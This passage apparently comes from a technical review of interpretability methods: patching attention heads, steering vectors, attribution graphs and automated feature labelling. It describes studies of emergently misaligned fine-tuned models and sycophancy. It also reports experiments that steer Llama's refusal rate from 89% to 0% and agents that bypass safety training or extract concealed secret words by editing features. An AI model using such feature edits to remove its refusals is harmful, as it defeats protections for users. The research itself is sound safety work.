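- To measure behaviour, they had the models write new responses. A response counted as misaligned if a judge model gave it less than 30 for alignment but at least 70 for coherence.

The second measure divides the total log-probability by the number of tokens because long responses would otherwise score lower just for being long. For example, 20 tokens with a log-probability of −1 each add up to −20, while 200 tokens at −0.5 each add up to −100, even though each token in the longer response is more likely.

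Three heads ranked in the top five in all three versions: heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18. Then, as each version wrote, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those from the original model.

| Share of misaligned responses | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
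| Five random heads from the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The effect is large for finance and sports but smaller and less certain for the medical version, since the 95% interval for the difference from random heads is 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. All these figures come from 16 responses to each of nine prompts, which brought out more misalignment than a broader set of 168 prompts.

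On these nine prompts, the three fine-tuned versions had almost no average preference for the fixed misaligned responses (between −0.022 and 0.013 per token), although 39 to 51% of the responses they generated were misaligned. The probability a model assigns to one particular bad answer is a poor guide to how often it generates bad answers.

Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one version to another. This recovered between 59% and 119% of the heads' usual effect on the preference for the fixed responses, so the heads are partly interchangeable. The results are better evidence for shared components than for a shared circuit, because the search covered individual heads and not the connections between them. As a control, they replaced the medical version's five heads in a model trained on good medical advice. This hardly changed that model's preference. They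 don't report which heads rank highest in that model, so the same heads might rank highly after any fine-tuning.

### One response under two prompts

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, run the same response after each of two prompts and use KL divergence to compare the model's next-token predictions at every position in the response. They repeat this with a response written under each prompt, so that the result doesn't depend on only one prompt's response. The prompts can differ in length because the comparison covers only the response.

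They applied this to stories about moral conflicts, with and without a suggestion that the author is in the wrong. The suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the search found explicit acknowledgement of it in only 113 of 500 responses. To find where the suggestion acts, they trained a small module to edit the activations under one prompt until the predictions matched those under the other. They then tested the most important positions by patching the original model. Much of the influence passed through the question and through filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation, so patching only the words that seem relevant to the moral judgement would have missed much of it.

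### Changing only the contrast prompts

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, August 2026) tested how much the contrast prompts matter. Its steering method uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active features, each with its own direction. It connects two features in different layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are similar. It then scores each connection by how often it occurs in the target prompts minus how often it occurs in the contrast prompts, and keeps the top 30. The method finds these connections through correlation rather than patching, so they form a circuit only in a loose sense.

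The Gemma-2-2B experiment kept the target prompts the same and replaced the contrast prompts. The table compares each result with the result from the original contrast prompts. Overlap is the Jaccard index of the connections, similarity is the cosine between the steering vectors (1 means the same direction), and reduction is how much steering lowered the behaviour's score.

| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: similarity | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: similarity | Sycophancy: reduction |
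|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample from the same source | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |

For toxicity, using unrelated web text left only 7% of the connections in common, but the steering vector stayed fairly similar and still worked. The vector averages the directions of many features, so different sets of features can produce similar vectors. Steering worked with two almost completely different sets of connections, which is another reason not to treat its success as proof of a circuit.

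For sycophancy, the result disappeared when the contrast prompts were unrelated text. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to format, since the target prompts are multiple-choice questions and the unrelated text is not. Suppose one connection responds to lettered options and occurs in all the target prompts, and another responds to the user's opinion and occurs in 60% of them. Against Wikipedia text, where neither occurs, they score 1.0 and 0.6, so connections for the format can fill the top 30. Against multiple-choice questions without the opinion, the first scores 0 and drops out. A generator that writes contrast prompts for such a task therefore has to keep the format while removing the behaviour. But matching the format may not be enough, because a new sample from the same source also cut the reduction from 0.070 to 0.014.

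For refusal, they used the same harmful request on both sides of each pair. They ran it once as usual, which produced a refusal, and once with a system prompt that got the model to comply. They then compared the features at the first token of the response. This removes the difference in topic that complicates CircuitKIT's refusal study, but only one side has the added system prompt. Steering against the resulting features lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 89% to 0%.

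### Length, style and text from another model

A pair of long responses can differ in more unintended ways than a pair that differs by a single word. Length is the easiest of these confounds to measure. Refusals tend to be short, and sycophantic responses may be longer. Dividing the score by the number of tokens corrects for length, but a head that responds to length or verbosity can still affect the score.

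Even carefully written data can contain such cues. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, a catalogue of data sets for steering and truthfulness tests, describes a classifier that uses six surface features of an answer, including length, negation and hedging. Without seeing the question, it ranked correct answers in TruthfulQA above incorrect ones 71.5% of the time. Removing the pairs in which such features revealed the correct answer left 476 of the 790 pairs.

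Matching the responses more closely helps. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) uses one set of answer pairs that differ in truthfulness but match in style, logic and length, and another set that express the same meaning in different styles. Some of the heads that best separated the paired answers were the same for both sets, so a head that responds to truthfulness may also respond to style. The catalogue also has 994 pairs of concise and verbose answers with the same meaning, and 1,000 pairs in formal and informal language. A researcher could rank the heads on these pairs too, and be cautious about any head that ranks highly both on them and on the behaviour under study.

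The words in a response also affect the model's activations, so a vector averaged over evil responses may partly reflect words such as "suffering" rather than the cause of the behaviour. Anthropic has some evidence against this, since the persona vector is already active before the response begins and predicts which persona the model will adopt.

The problem is harder to rule out when one model writes the text and another reads it. In Haseeb and Tahir's study, the finance and sports versions read pairs written by the medical version. Because the medical version wrote both responses in each pair, its general style should mostly cancel, but any habit that appears only in its misaligned responses does not. Using the same 50 pairs also makes the three misalignment directions more alike, so the same heads are more likely to rank highly. A better test would be to have each version write its own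 pairs, then check whether the three heads still recur.

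## Generated prompts for circuits traced from a single input

Some methods avoid the problem of matching two prompts by tracing the circuit from only one. ACC++, IBCircuit and CD-T work this way, and so do attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. An attribution graph is made of features, which are much smaller parts than attention heads. Researchers still have to work out what the features mean, and they have begun to use generated prompts for that.

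### Building an attribution graph

A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes circuits of neurons hard to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) therefore uses a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the target model's MLP layers. It has up to 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at each token. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model.

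The replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original. For an 18-layer model, the two agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. This was a fairly hard sample, because the researchers kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study one prompt, they add a correction for the transcoder's errors and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

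With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" gets input from a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5, from a "capital" feature with activation 1 and weight 1, and 0.5 from a correction. The total is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, and "Texas" supplies two thirds of it.

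The full graph is far too large to read. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain. People then combine features with similar roles into supernodes. For example, when a model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but they can be combined because only the word's first letter matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found that "no automated method was sufficient". They check a finished graph by suppressing a supernode in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions, which are mostly accurate.

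*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) made the method available for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The user supplies a single prompt, whereas earlier tools required a data set and a metric.

### What the graph adds and what it misses

Patching compares an activation with its value on another prompt, while an attribution graph compares a feature with its absence. This changes what counts as part of the circuit. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths to "basketball". One starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, and the other from "Michael Jordan" and promotes basketball. Patching against the same sentence about a tennis player would mainly find the second path, because "plays" and "sport" appear in both prompts.

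The graph therefore explains the answer more fully, but it doesn't isolate the choice of basketball over tennis. Users of circuit-tracer can recover some of the contrast by tracing a logit difference instead of a single logit.

Freezing the attention weights is a more serious limitation, because the graph then shows what information the attention heads move but not why they attend where they do. Where to attend is the central step in the sentence about Mary and John, since GPT-2 small picks the right name by steering attention away from "John". An attribution graph could show "Mary" reaching the output without showing why the model copied it instead of "John". An ordinary contrastive pair can reveal the reason. Hanna and colleagues mention later work that tries to include attention in the graphs.

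### Probe prompting on a capitals question

Birardi proposed probe prompting in November 2025 as a way to automate the grouping. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe the current version. Their main example is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". The model is thought to get there by way of Texas. The method has four steps:

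1. It selects the features with the most influence on the answer, 1,182 in this case.
2. A generator model lists the main concepts in the prompt and writes a short probe prompt for each, keeping the sentence structure similar.
3. The target model reads the probes, and the software records where each feature is active.
4. Fixed rules assign each feature a role and a name, and features with the same role and name form a supernode.

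The table shows the probes for Dallas and the activations of one feature.

| Prompt | Where the feature is active |
|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is (original) | "is" (3.6) |
| A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas | Nowhere visible |
| The capital city of Texas is Austin | "is" (26.3) |
| A state in the United States is Texas | Nowhere visible |
| The primary city serving as the seat of government for a state is the capital city | "as" (17.0), "the" before "seat" (20.9), "is" (29.9), "the" before "capital" (62.9) |
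| The state in which a city is located is the state containing | Nowhere visible |

From the original prompt alone, this looks like a feature for the word "is". The probes suggest that it promotes a particular output, and its label under the rules is "Say (capital)". It remains unclear whether that output is the word "capital" or the name of a capital city, since the feature is also active just before "Austin". Comparing "The capital city of Texas is" with "The largest city of Texas is" would be a cleaner test, because only one word changes.

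The other three roles are a detector for a single word (such as "iPhone"), a detector for a broader concept (such as the painter Edward Hopper and his works), and a relationship feature that is weakly active across much of the sentence.

Probes are easier to write than patching pairs. They can differ in length, because the software processes each one separately, and their answers can be longer than one token. But they can still contain confounds. The Dallas probes mention only one state, Texas, so a feature that responds to any American state could be mislabeled "Texas". A near miss such as "The capital city of Ohio is Columbus" would expose the mistake. Birardi and Paulo leave probes of this kind to future work.

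The rules put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The graph's completeness score, the share of the input to its nodes that comes from grouped features, was 0.83. Its replacement score, the share of the influence from prompt to answer that flows through grouped features, was 0.53. A graph that a person had annotated for the same prompt scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement, but it had only 21 features, and including more features tends to raise both scores.

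The scores also don't measure whether the groups make sense. On the Michael Jordan prompt, one of five in Birardi's first version, three different ways of grouping the same features scored almost the same. Even the ungrouped graph had a replacement score of only 0.69, so nearly a third of the influence passed through the transcoder's errors, which nobody can interpret.

The main argument for automation is that it saves time. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph, and the first version gave a time of 10 to 20 minutes for the semi-automatic procedure.

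### Swapping one state for another

The newer version adds a causal test. Birardi and Paulo suppress the Texas prompt's supernodes and amplify those from the Ohio prompt to turn an answer about Texas into one about Ohio. They count the swap as successful if the model's continuation contains the start of the new answer. As a control, they intervene on the same number of features from the same layers, drawn at random from outside the relevant supernodes.

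| Question | Pairs | Success with supernodes | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The gap is too large to be chance, but the success rates are best cases. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of supernodes, searched for a strength that worked if a swap failed, and kept the best result. With all three kinds of supernode at the default strength, only about 31% of the state swaps worked. The criterion for success is also lenient. One swap from a Seurat painting to a Monet counted as a success although "Claude" reached a probability of only about 6% and "Georges" remained much more likely.

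For swaps that end in Austin, the researchers could also use the human annotation. The automatic supernodes worked for 40 of 49 starting states and the human ones for 38. But the swaps amplified an average of 4 features with the human supernodes and about 97 with the automatic ones, which suggests that many of the automatically grouped features contribute little.

Failed swaps reveal labels that are slightly wrong. When the researchers amplified the "company" features for Oculus, the model named a product, the Rift, instead of the founder. With a "Kansas" group, it named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The researchers found both mistakes only because they compared two prompts with different answers. Leaving the second prompt out of the search therefore delays choosing a contrast until someone wants to test the labels.

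### Labelling features without probe prompts

A model can also group features by their descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives GPT-5 mini, for each feature, five texts that strongly activate it and the tokens it promotes and suppresses. GPT-5 mini describes the features, sorts the descriptions into supernodes, and then merges or removes groups in a final pass. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

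The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas, for 97 of 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries. It missed a relevant feature in two of the other cases, and the pruned graph contained no relevant feature in the third. GPT-5 mini receives the question and the target model's top three predictions, so it could have guessed that there should be a Texas group. The researchers therefore tested the groups in the target model. Suppressing them generally made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely.

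Patel and colleagues also compared their supernodes with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a model read a description of a supernode and picked which of ten described features belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time for human supernodes and 81 to 83% for automatic ones of similar size. This test favours a pipeline that groups features by their descriptions, whereas people may group them by their connections. When the model had to pick out texts that activate the supernode, its score was about 82% for both kinds.

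The pipeline ignores each feature's layer, position and connections. This does little harm for prompts about capitals, where the concepts have obvious names, but the pipeline's labels were too coarse to capture how the model does arithmetic.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses those connections instead. For each neuron, it calculates which words in the prompt activate it and which answers it promotes, then groups neurons that are similar in both. This can capture relevant words that descriptions based on nearby text miss. Beyond the first three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the preceding eight tokens were not enough to explain why a typical neuron was active.

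To score a label, a second model uses it to predict the group's effects. Across eight groups from the capitals task, the predictions for input words correlated with the real values at 0.77 for automatic labels and 0.78 for human ones. For output words, the correlations were 0.81 for automatic labels and 0.65 for human ones. The automatic labels had an advantage because the system writes several candidates and keeps the one with the best score. People still choose the number of groups.

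### Agents that test labels and answer questions

A feature's most activating texts can suggest a label that is too broad or wrong. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that tests labels on new prompts. For each label, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. It then scores the label on seven measures and uses the weakest scores to revise it.

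One feature's original label referred to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the texts also had informal French in common. The final label, "informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts", is an improvement, but it makes several claims at once. Showing that informality matters would require controls in formal French, because English controls would show only that French matters. When two very different labels score about equally well, the agent reports that the feature may have several meanings.

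A refined label scored higher than the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label was compared with up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a refined label would score highest 80% of the time. The refined labels resemble one another, so the chance level is probably lower, but these results are weak evidence that refinement helps.

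The agent explains individual features, not whole circuits. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues let agents follow the connections in an attribution graph to answer questions such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. They tested the agents on finding spurious features in classifiers, extracting a secret word from models trained to conceal it, and bypassing a model's safety training by changing its features. The agents matched or beat task-specific methods that don't use the graph. Where they only matched those methods, the graph may have added little. An agent can also succeed at any of these tasks without describing the circuit correctly.

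### Finding behaviours in ordinary text

A method that needs only one prompt can run on existing text. An early abstract of *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports an exploratory run on 200 prompts from Wikipedia, which Patel and colleagues later extended to 1,000. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting the annotated graphs were, and the researchers looked at ten and judged two worth presenting. Nobody reviewed the other 990, so it isn't clear how many interesting graphs the filter missed.

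In one of the two, Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the prompt doesn't mention water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that it was planning ahead. But "Fork" is common in river names, so the features could just be helping to predict that word.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had already automated the choice of behaviours on a larger scale. They took a large collection of text and clustered next-word predictions that the model processed similarly, as measured, for instance, by their training gradients. They then searched for a circuit for each cluster in Pythia-70M, using features from sparse autoencoders. They estimated how setting each feature to zero would change the probability of the actual next word, instead of using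 a corrupted prompt. This is less disruptive than zeroing a whole attention head, because most features are inactive on any given text.

This produced thousands of circuits without anyone writing a prompt pair. One cluster contained sequences such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3", and another contained sentences in which the next word is "to". Each cluster's circuit combined several mechanisms. In the second, some features promoted "to" after words like "asked", while others promoted it after an object, as in "he would like Britain to". Rai and colleagues obtained a similar mixture by deliberately combining two tasks. Because the texts in a cluster share no template, Marks and colleagues sum the scores over positions, which can hide effects that cancel out.

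They call the evaluation of these clusters and circuits an open problem. To measure faithfulness, they returned to contrastive pairs about subject-verb agreement. About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on these pairs, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. However, some of the nodes were error terms, which hold whatever the autoencoders failed to capture, and removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.
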